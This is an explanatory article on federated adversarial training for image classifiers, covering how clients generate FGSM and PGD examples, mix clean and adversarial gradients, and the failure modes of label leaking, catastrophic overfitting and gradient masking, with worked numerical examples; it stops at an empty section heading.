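# Federated adversarial training: how clients mix clean and adversarial gradients and a server aggregates them

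## Adversarial examples and federated learning

Federated adversarial training (FAT) combines federated learning, in which many parties, called clients, train one shared model without pooling their data, with adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool with slightly altered inputs. Federated learning alone leaves a model about as easy to fool as any other. In FAT, each client alters some of its own training examples so that the current model gets them wrong, trains on both altered and unaltered examples, and sends the resulting update to a server. The server averages the updates into a new shared model and sends it back to the clients.

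### How a small change fools a classifier

A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible label. The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the model is, where θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct label. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 10% gives a loss of about 2.30. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ contains, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against this gradient, which is computed each time on a small group of examples called a batch.

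An attacker can hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x instead. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, so the attacker can see which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed limit signs.

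The perturbation budget, ε, is a fixed limit on how much the attacker can change an input. Most work on FAT measures it in the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single input value, so a perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. A colour image stores three values per pixel (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 levels, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The budget is written as a fraction because software usually rescales pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, where 8/255 is about 0.031. The norm doesn't limit how many values change, so the attacker may alter all 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image at once.

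*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes much of neural networks' vulnerability to the way small changes to many inputs add up. A unit in a network multiplies each of d inputs by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by ε·a·d, where a is the average size of the weights. With ε = 8/255, d = 3,072 and a = 0.01, the sum changes by about 0.96, although each input changes by only about 0.031. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

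Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step along the sign of the input gradient. It raised one network's error rate to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. Training on randomly perturbed digits barely helped, with 86.2% error in the better of two versions. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%. A budget of 0.25 would badly distort a photograph, but people can still read the altered digits because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper. Papers therefore allow larger budgets for digits than for colour images.

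Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a named attack has altered them within the budget, and it depends heavily on the attack. In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a federated model on unaltered MNIST digits and reached 99.01% clean accuracy. Accuracy fell to 28.35% under FGSM. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps, it fell to 5.29% after 20 steps and to zero after 40. Testing with FGSM alone would have suggested that the model had some robustness.

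### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

For a given example (x, y) and the current parameters θ, the inner maximization searches for the change δ within the budget that raises the loss the most, as an attacker would. E is the average over examples from the data distribution D. The outer minimization searches for the parameters that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible. In practice, training alternates between the two searches by attacking a batch, updating the parameters on the attacked inputs, and attacking the next batch from scratch,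 because the updated model has different weak points.

This objective is attractive because it gives a guarantee that if the worst-case loss is small for an input, no change within the budget can fool the model on that input. The guarantee does not cover larger changes, so training at 8/255 guarantees nothing against attacks at 16/255. It also depends on the inner search finding the true maximum, which no fast method can ensure for a neural network because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the peaks had very similar heights. This is decent evidence that a gradient-based attacker will not do much better than PGD, though they acknowledge that isolated higher peaks may exist. Their best models, trained on pooled data, kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 (small colour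 photographs in ten classes) against the strongest attacks they tried.

### Why the data stays with the clients

The inner search needs the example x itself, which whoever trains the model does not always have. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a Google paper, introduced federated learning with phones in mind. The most useful data for a keyboard or photo app is what people actually type and photograph, which includes their passwords. Hospitals and other organisations face a related problem when confidentiality or the law prevents them from sharing records. Federated learning instead sends the model to the devices or organisations that hold the data.

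Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by researchers from some two dozen institutions, break one exchange between server and clients, a round, into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the available clients. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered Wi-Fi.
2. The selected clients download the current parameters and a training program.
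3. Each client trains on its own data and computes an update. In FAT the client makes its adversarial examples here, since nobody else holds the originals.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them, and may drop clients that take too long.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model.

Avent and colleagues estimate that training on phones typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds. A collaboration between organisations may have 2 to 100 clients. Research on federated adversarial training tends to be smaller in scale than training on phones. For example, Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients and picked 10 in each round.

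Clients in federated learning keep their raw data, but the updates they send can still leak information about it. McMahan and colleagues point out that for some simple text models, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient reveal exactly which words the user has entered. They claim only that an update generally contains much less information than the raw data.

Clients also differ in the data they hold. Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples come from the same distribution, and non-IID when they do not. McMahan and colleagues built both cases from the 60,000 training images of MNIST. For the IID version, they shuffled the images and gave 600 to each of 100 clients, so every client had all ten digits in roughly equal numbers. For the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave each client two blocks,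 so most clients had only two digits. A client with only threes and sevens can make adversarial examples only from those digits, and a model that works well on its data may work poorly for other clients. McMahan and colleagues call this split pathological, but they also expect any real user's data to be unrepresentative of the whole population.

### Altered inputs and dishonest clients

The word "adversarial" covers two kinds of attack in federated learning, evasion and poisoning, and FAT addresses only evasion. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to the trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training. Vassilev and colleagues separate the two by the stage at which they happen. They note that attackers who tamper with the model directly are especially common in federated learning, where a malicious client can send the server a bad update. Clients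 that may send anything are also called Byzantine clients.

FAT defends against evasion by changing what honest clients compute. It gives the server no way to recognise dishonest clients, and plain averaging includes their harmful updates with the rest. Most FAT methods nevertheless assume that clients are honest, according to *Lorica* (2025), which proposes robust fine-tuning of models for individual clients.

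The practical importance of the second danger, poisoning, is debatable. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) object that many papers on poisoning let the attacker control 10% to 25% of all clients, which for a phone keyboard with a billion users could mean more than ten million people. They consider evasion the more realistic threat, and the attack they study needs only one client. This client takes part in training, uses its own copy of the model to craft adversarial examples, and sends them to other clients, whose models tend to make the same mistakes. Filtering updates does not stop this attack, because the client doesn't need to send the server any bad ones.

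### What ordinary federated training does against altered inputs

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested whether averaging the work of many clients removes some of a model's weak points. Using six image datasets, they trained one model on pooled data (central training) and another by federated learning, both on clean examples only, and attacked both with 40 steps of PGD.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Clean accuracy, central (%) | Clean accuracy, federated (%) | Robust accuracy, both (%) |
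|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.42 | 99.01 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32/255 | 92.47 | 88.51 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 94.26 | 85.81 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.031 | 86.93 | 81.28 | 0 |
| ImageNet-12 | 0.031 | 78.96 | 71.65 | 0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.031 | 57.93 | 49.79 | 0 |

Federated training lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 to 8.5 points and gave no protection at these budgets on any dataset. Every robust score was zero, so the comparison cannot show whether a federated model is slightly easier or harder to fool than a central one.

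Xiong and colleagues got similar results more recently. They trained plain models on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, using FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that keeps each client's model close to the shared one. Clean accuracy ranged from about 76% to 98%, depending on the dataset, the network and the split of the data. Four attacks with a budget of 8/255 each reduced accuracy to below 1% in every case, although the attacker used its own local model and had no access to the victim's. When the data was IID, FAT raised the accuracy of one of the CIFAR-10 models under attack to between 78% and 84%. These figures are far higher than the 46% reported by Mądry and colleagues, but they come from a weaker test, in which adversarial examples are made on one model and used against another. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored more than 64% against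 attacks of that kind.

In December 2019, Avent and colleagues listed the use of adversarial training in federated learning as an open problem and considered it unclear how the method would behave on non-IID data. *FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to combine the two, a year later. On FE-MNIST, a collection of handwritten characters from 3,500 users, plain federated averaging reached 82.61% clean accuracy but 0.0% robust accuracy. Zizzo and colleagues then had each client replace part of every batch with adversarial examples and compute a single gradient over the mixture.

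## How a client makes adversarial examples with FGSM and PGD

A client makes the adversarial examples in a batch by at least approximately solving the inner maximization of the min-max objective, usually with FGSM or PGD.

### FGSM: one step from a linear approximation

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM by treating the loss as linear near the clean input. For a small change δ, the loss is roughly its current value plus the slope times the change:

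$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_j g_j\,\delta_j, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

Here g_j is the gradient entry for input value j. The first term does not depend on δ, so the client only has to make the sum as large as possible. Because the maximum norm limits each δ_j separately, the client can maximize each term by itself, choosing +ε where g_j is positive and −ε where it is negative. This gives the FGSM formula:

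$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. The client computes the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass, with the parameters held fixed. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes an option to clip the adversarial example to the valid input range.

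For example, a two-input logistic model with parameters θ = (2, −1) and labels +1 and −1 gives label +1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)). A client holds the input x = (0.5, 0.2) with the label y = +1. The margin y(θ·x), which measures how firmly the model favours the correct label, is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. The loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), or 0.371.

The gradient of this loss with respect to x is −y(1 − p)θ, where p is the probability of the correct label. With p = 0.690, the gradient is −0.310 × (2, −1) = (−0.620, 0.310). Its signs are (−1, +1), so with ε = 0.2 the client lowers the first coordinate of x by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2.

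| | Input | Margin | Probability of the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean example | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | 69.0% | 0.371 |
| FGSM example | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.2 | 55.0% | 0.598 |

The model still classifies the altered input correctly, so strictly speaking the attack failed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, therefore call such outputs candidate adversarial images. Adversarial training uses all of them, since even those that don't fool the model raise the loss.

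On this model, FGSM finds the input with the highest loss in the whole budget. The loss depends on x only through the margin, which is a weighted sum, so no change within the budget can lower the margin by more than ε(|2| + |−1|) = 0.6, and FGSM lowers it by exactly that much. The linear approximation underestimates the new loss (it predicts 0.557), but FGSM uses only the direction, which is correct. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic model to tell handwritten threes from sevens, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

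A deep network's gradient changes with its input, so the signs that the client computes at x may be wrong by the time the input has moved a full ε. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. These units divide the input space into regions, and the network's output is linear only inside each region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that clean images and their FGSM versions lay in different regions, and that the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This counts against the theory that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. It matters less for using FGSM at small ε, where, according to Mądry and colleagues, the loss is often linear enough that FGSM and PGD find similar examples.

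### PGD: several steps, each brought back inside the budget

PGD takes a short FGSM step, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big), \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1$$

The step size is α and the number of steps is T. The projection Π brings the point back inside the budget. Under the maximum norm, it clips each input value to within ε of its clean value. The last point, x^(T), is the adversarial example.

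In the worked example, PGD takes three steps of α = 0.1. The first two move the input from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.3) and then to (0.3, 0.4). The third would move it to (0.2, 0.5), which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to (0.3, 0.4). PGD has no advantage over FGSM here because the signs of the gradient never change. In a deep network they can change at every step, and PGD can adjust its direction accordingly.

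PGD usually begins at a random point inside the budget, drawing each value of the starting change uniformly between −ε and ε. The version that begins at the clean input is the basic iterative method. A random start helps because different starts lead to different peaks of the loss, and so to different adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues used one start per image in each pass over the data, since the next pass would draw a new one.

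Together, α and T determine how far an input value can travel. A client that starts from the clean input needs αT to be at least ε to reach the edge of the budget. A value that starts at one edge needs 2ε to reach the other. These are the settings that Zizzo and colleagues gave their clients:

| Dataset | Budget ε | Steps T | Step size α | αT as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 | 1.3 |
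| FE-MNIST | 0.3 | up to 40 | 0.01 | 1.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 15 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | 2/255 | 2.5 |

The MNIST settings are those of Mądry and colleagues, who used 7 steps of 2/255 for CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, a pixel that starts at its clean value reaches the edge of the allowed range only if all 15 steps go in the same direction, so the attack probably leaves some of the budget unused. The CIFAR-10 settings leave plenty of room for a pixel to reverse direction and still reach the edge.

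Each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass. *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* (2022) estimates that a half-adversarial batch with seven steps takes about 4.5 times as much computation as an ordinary batch.

### What the client needs and when it remakes the examples

Both formulas use only the input x, its label y and the parameters θ. The client has all three at the start of a round, so it can make adversarial examples without extra communication. *CalFAT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a method for clients with different mixes of labels, accordingly defines each client's objective using that client's own examples and copy of the model.

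The client has to attack each batch afresh because its copy of the model changes during training. In the worked example, suppose that training had moved the second weight from −1 to 0.5. The old adversarial input (0.3, 0.4) would now have a margin of 0.8, while the new worst input, (0.3, 0.0), would have a margin of 0.6. The client would be training on an input that is no longer the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore kept remaking their examples against the current model.

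Jia, Chen and Wu (2026), in *SAFE*, give pseudocode that does the same on a federated client. Their clients hold brain-signal recordings (EEG), one person's per client. For each batch in each local epoch, meaning one pass over the client's own data, the client:

1. computes the FGSM change using its current parameters;
2. replaces the batch with its altered version;
3. updates the parameters on the altered batch, and moves on to the next one.

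The server receives only the final parameters. Because the client makes the examples locally, they target its own copy of the model, which may have drifted some way from the shared model by the end of the round. Xiong and colleagues instead have each client run PGD on a separate local model in each round, because the attacks they want to resist come from other clients' models.

### Label leaking

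FGSM takes much less computation than PGD, but training on it can produce a model that resists only FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues found an odd case of this when they trained a network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Attacking the network with FGSM raised its accuracy from 76.6% on clean images to between 86.2% and 88.7%, depending on the perturbation budget.

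FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, and its single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way. A network can learn to recognise this change and infer the label from it, an effect that "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" calls label leaking. By the paper's definition, a label has leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. The researchers had overlooked the effect in their earlier work on MNIST because it was small. The network of Goodfellow and colleagues leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images at a perturbation budget of 0.3.

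The remedy was to stop using the true label when making the examples. A client can instead use the model's most likely prediction, or step towards the model's least likely class. With the least-likely-class version, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and, as one would expect, lower on attacked ones, at 72.0% to 73.4%. The client still needs the true label to train on the altered image.

This probably does not remove the underlying problem. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports that networks still classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones when the examples were made without true labels. It attributes this to the one-step change lowering the loss of a network trained this way, over a range of small budgets. Kurakin and colleagues' repaired network also had little robustness. Against the basic iterative method at a budget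 of 8/255, its accuracy was 23.5%, slightly worse than the 26.4% of a network that had never seen an adversarial example.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can also work for a while and then fail suddenly, which *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named catastrophic overfitting. The model overfits to the FGSM attack, and its accuracy under PGD drops to zero, even on the training data. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), this happened around the 13th epoch, and accuracy under FGSM jumped at the same time. A client that monitored only FGSM accuracy would therefore mistake the collapse for an improvement.

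Wong and colleagues found a simple fix, which is to start the single step from a random point within the perturbation budget. They trained CIFAR-10 models centrally with a budget of 8/255 and tested them against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean input | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
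| FGSM from the clean input, stopped early | 71.14 | 38.86 | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

With the right step size, random-start FGSM came within five points of PGD in less than a fifth of the time. A step of 16/255, long enough to push every pixel to the edge of the allowed range from any starting point, caused the collapse again.

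Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it adds variety, because FGSM from the clean input changes each pixel by exactly −ε, 0 or +ε, so the model never trains on changes in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that random starts make the changes smaller on average, and the linear approximation is better over shorter distances. In the worked example, if the random start shifts the input by (0.1, −0.05), a step of 0.2 ends at (0.4, 0.35), a smaller total change that gives a loss of 0.493 instead of 0.598. The 2020 explanation also fits the failure at 16/255 in the table.

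If this explanation is right, the random start should help less as the perturbation budget grows, and it does. At 16/255, random-start FGSM reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 30.65% for PGD training. The benefit also fades during training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start postponed the collapse from the 20th epoch to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) dropped the random start and ran PGD for a few batches whenever the model began to collapse. The model collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, which suggests that recovery matters more than where the attack step starts.

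Later fixes try to keep the linear approximation accurate or the examples varied. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes several, including N-FGSM, which uses larger changes and skips the projection, and GradAlign, which trains the model to have similar gradients at clean and altered inputs. It also notes that none of them adequately explains the mechanism behind the collapse.

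Wong and colleagues' early-stopping check is probably the safeguard that takes a client the least computation. They periodically ran PGD on a small batch of training data and watched for a sudden drop in accuracy. A client can do this without sharing any data, but stopping is harder to arrange in a federation because the shared model keeps training across rounds and other clients may not have seen a drop.

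### Gradient masking

A model can do well on FGSM examples by becoming robust or by reshaping its loss around each training input so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction. The second outcome, called gradient masking, makes the model look robust, but an attacker can still exploit its weak points by finding them another way.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that one-step training can lead to gradient masking. Its objective has a degenerate global minimum, where the training loss is as low as possible but a linear function no longer approximates the model's loss well. Minimizing the training loss therefore doesn't favor a robust model over a masked one. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) attributes most of the apparent robustness of one-step training to masking. Catastrophic overfitting looks like a sudden switch to the same kind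 of solution, since FGSM stops finding adversarial examples while PGD still finds them.

Random-start FGSM can produce robustness that does not come from gradient masking. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with it and used mixed-integer programming to calculate exactly how many test images no attack could break within a budget of 0.1. Masking does not affect this method because it does not follow gradients. It verified 96.8% of the images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Such exact checks are practical only for small networks and small budgets.

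Larger models need indirect checks for gradient masking, such as comparing weak attacks with strong ones. Chen and colleagues trained a federated CIFAR-10 model on PGD examples, using the method of Zizzo and colleagues. Its accuracy was 29.14% under FGSM and 26.27% under 20 steps of PGD. The small gap is a good sign but not proof, because masking can mislead PGD too. Zizzo and colleagues showed this with a dishonest client that deliberately planted masking in the shared model. The resulting MNIST model scored 81.99% under PGD, but only 0.29% once the attacker rescaled the model's outputs before taking the gradient.

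### Choosing between FGSM and PGD on a client

Federated studies have used both FGSM and PGD, mostly for practical reasons. Jia and colleagues chose FGSM because their clients have limited computing power. *Robust Smart Home Face Recognition under Starving Federated Data* (2022) used random-start FGSM with a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, the best FGSM setting in Wong and colleagues' table. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) used PGD, despite the extra computation, to resist stronger attacks, and also had clients add images with random noise.

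It is hard to tell from these choices how much robustness a federation loses by using FGSM, because the studies also differ in data, networks and training methods. The clearest comparisons come from central training, where the same model was trained with each attack. In addition to the CIFAR-10 results above, *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared the attacks when adapting pretrained image models to new tasks. When only the final layer was trained, FGSM training stayed stable even at a budget of 32/255, but the model was half as robust as its PGD-trained counterpart. The researchers attributed this to the weaker attack, since training had not collapsed.

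Results from centralized training may be too optimistic for federated clients. A client with little data may pass over it many times in one round, and a collapse in robustness on a few clients would spread to the rest when the server averages their updates. Random-start FGSM seems a reasonable choice for weak devices when the perturbation budget is small, provided that clients regularly test the model with PGD. At budgets around 16/255, the evidence from centralized training favours PGD for any client with enough computing power to run it.

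## How clean and adversarial gradients are mixed

Once a client has attacked K of the N examples in a batch, it runs the whole batch through the model and computes a single gradient with respect to the parameters θ. Zizzo and colleagues write this mixed gradient as two sums:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_{\theta}L(\theta, x_i^{\text{adv}}, y_i)\;+\;\sum_{i=K+1}^{N}\nabla_{\theta}L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Each adversarial example keeps the label of the clean original it replaces. In their first experiments, half of every batch was adversarial.

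### The objective behind the mixed gradient

Dividing by N turns the two sums into a weighted average. The K adversarial terms get the weight K/N = r, and the N − K clean terms get the weight 1 − r. If the client picks the K examples at random, the average over each group estimates the gradient of an expected loss, so the mixed gradient estimates the gradient of

$$J(\theta) = (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big] + r\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

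With r = 0 this is ordinary training, and with r = 1 it is the min-max objective. Each client takes the expectations over its own data, so each has its own J.

The worst-case input depends on θ, but the client treats the adversarial example as fixed when it computes the gradient of the adversarial term. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem. For a continuously differentiable loss, the gradient at the worst input, with that input held fixed, gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. These conditions are not fully met in practice, because ReLU units are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In their training runs, however, the loss on freshly made adversarial examples fell steadily, which is empirical evidence that the method still works. With FGSM or a short PGD run, it is safer to read the second term of J as the loss under that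 attack than as the true worst case.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried to make training account for how the attack changes as the model's parameters change. FGSM prevents this because its sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so they used differentiable perturbations instead, such as a scaled gradient. These examples regularized the model much less than FGSM examples did, perhaps because they are easier to classify.

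Zizzo and colleagues sum the gradients instead of averaging them, so the result is N times larger and needs a learning rate N times smaller for the same step. Chen and colleagues, who call the method MixFAT, write it as a client objective and divide by the size of the client's dataset. In their formula, a set number of the client's examples are adversarial and the rest are clean. If this split stayed fixed, the client would never train on clean versions of the adversarial examples, so it should reshuffle its data before each epoch.

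### A mixed batch of two examples

In the worked example, the model has θ = (2, −1), and FGSM with ε = 0.2 has moved the client's first input from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.4). The client adds a second, clean input, (0.1, 0.6), with the label −1. The batch has N = 2, K = 1 and r = 0.5.

For this model, the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is −y(1 − p)x, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The factor 1 − p, or error factor, measures how far the model is from being certain of the correct label.

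| Input | Label | Margin | Error factor | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4), adversarial | +1 | 0.2 | 0.450 | (−0.135, −0.180) |
| (0.1, 0.6), clean | −1 | 0.4 | 0.401 | (0.040, 0.241) |
| Mean of the two | | | | (−0.047, 0.030) |

This model is simple enough to check Danskin's theorem directly. Since FGSM lowers the margin by exactly ε(|θ₁| + |θ₂|), the worst-case loss is log(1 + e^(−margin + ε(|θ₁| + |θ₂|))), where the margin is the clean input's. Differentiating this loss with respect to θ gives −0.450 × (0.3, 0.4), which is the gradient in the table.

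The clean first input would have given (−0.155, −0.062), and the mean would have been (−0.057, 0.089). Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so both the clean and mixed batches would increase the first weight and make the second more negative. The mixed batch changes both weights less than the clean batch does, and the second only a third as much. This makes sense as a defence, because the attacker's power over this model is proportional to the total size of the weights.

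The share r understates the influence of the adversarial examples. The first input has an error factor of 0.450 in adversarial form and 0.310 in clean form, so in a batch with equal numbers of both forms, the adversarial half would supply 59% of the total error factor. The imbalance tends to grow during training as the clean examples become easy. If clean examples had a 90% probability of the correct label, their error factor would be 0.1, and they would contribute less than a fifth of the total in an evenly split batch with adversarial examples at 0.450.

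### Mixed batches before federated learning

Mixing clean and adversarial examples is as old as FGSM itself. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the objective

$$\alpha\,L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta,\, x_{\text{adv}},\, y)$$

with α = 0.5 in all their experiments (this α is a weight, not the PGD step size). They reported that this was an initial guess that worked well enough for them not to try others. Every example counts in both forms, with equal weight. Part of their aim was to improve accuracy on clean inputs, and on MNIST the error of one network on unaltered digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%.

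Kurakin and colleagues replaced part of each batch instead, as Zizzo and colleagues later did. They also put a separate weight, written here as w, on each adversarial example:

$$\frac{1}{(N-K) + wK}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}} L(\theta,x_i,y_i) + w\sum_{\text{adversarial}} L(\theta,x_i^{\text{adv}},y_i)\Big)$$

Kurakin and colleagues used batches of N = 32 examples, of which K = 16 were adversarial, and weighted the loss on each adversarial example by w = 0.3. The adversarial half therefore carried only 4.8/20.8, or 23%, of the weight, which offsets its larger error factors. A client could adjust the balance through w without changing its computation, whereas changing K would change how many examples it has to attack. Kurakin and colleagues also drew a different perturbation budget ε for each example, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that value. Their training resembled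 a federation in that it ran on 50 machines, each with its own batch of 32, but all the machines drew on the same ImageNet data.

Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples only, as the min-max objective requires. Mixed batches come from the two earlier papers, although Zizzo and colleagues cite Mądry and colleagues for them. According to Kurakin and colleagues, Huang and colleagues had already replaced entire batches with adversarial examples in 2015, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that this does less harm to clean accuracy on such small datasets than on ImageNet.

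### Splitting the batch or pairing the examples

A client can therefore split its batch, so that each example appears either clean or adversarial, or pair the examples, so that each appears in both forms. *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data* (Luo, Zhu et al., 2021) describes a paired version for federated clients, in which the loss is an unweighted sum over a client's clean examples and their PGD versions. In the paper's own method, clients instead keep their private examples clean and make adversarial examples only from a public dataset, so they can exchange the adversarial examples without revealing private data.

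On average, an evenly split batch and an evenly weighted paired batch give the same gradient. In the worked example, FGSM moves the second input to (0.3, 0.4), where its gradient is (0.165, 0.220). If the client attacks only the first input, the mean gradient is (−0.047, 0.030), and if it attacks only the second, the mean is (0.005, 0.079). These two means average to (−0.021, 0.055), which is also the mean of all four gradients in the paired batch.

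A paired batch of N examples and a split batch of 2N examples both produce N clean and N adversarial gradients, using the same amount of computation. But the split batch covers twice as many distinct examples, and the two gradients in a pair often point in similar directions. For the first input in the worked example, the angle between them is about 31 degrees. Splitting is therefore probably the better use of computation when a client has plenty of data.

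Pairing the clean and adversarial forms of each example suits a client with few examples, since the client will go through all of them many times anyway. Pairing is also necessary for any loss that compares a model's outputs on the two forms. For example, adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty for the difference between the two outputs.

In the worked example, both attacked inputs land on (0.3, 0.4), one with the label +1 and the other with −1, so no model can classify both correctly, whichever arrangement is used. An entirely adversarial batch would give a mean gradient of only (0.015, 0.020), because the two examples' gradients point in opposite directions and nearly cancel.

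### What a mixed batch costs

Training on a clean batch takes one forward and one backward pass for each of the N examples. In a mixed batch, the client first attacks K examples with T steps each, which adds KT passes, and then trains on all N. The total is N + KT passes, so relative to a clean batch the cost is

$$\frac{N+KT}{N} = 1 + rT$$

With r = 0.5, a mixed batch takes 6 times as much compute as a clean one when T = 10, and 1.5 times as much with FGSM. A paired batch takes 2 + T times as much as a clean one, because the client attacks all N examples and then trains on 2N.

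| Batch | FGSM (T = 1) | T = 7 | T = 10 | T = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, r = 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2 | 5 |
| Split, r = 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 21 |
| Adversarial only, r = 1 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 41 |
| Paired | 3 | 9 | 12 | 42 |

These figures are approximate because they count only passes through the network and assume that each pass takes the same amount of computation. They fit the rule of thumb in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Zizzo and colleagues used 40 steps and r = 0.5 on MNIST, so each batch took about 21 times as much computation as a clean one.

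Clients do all the extra computation, and the updates they send stay the same size. The adversarial share therefore matters in practice for phones and other weak devices, apart from its effect on accuracy. In 2026, Xiong and colleagues still listed heavy computation as a drawback of adversarial training.

### TRADES: comparing the two predictions

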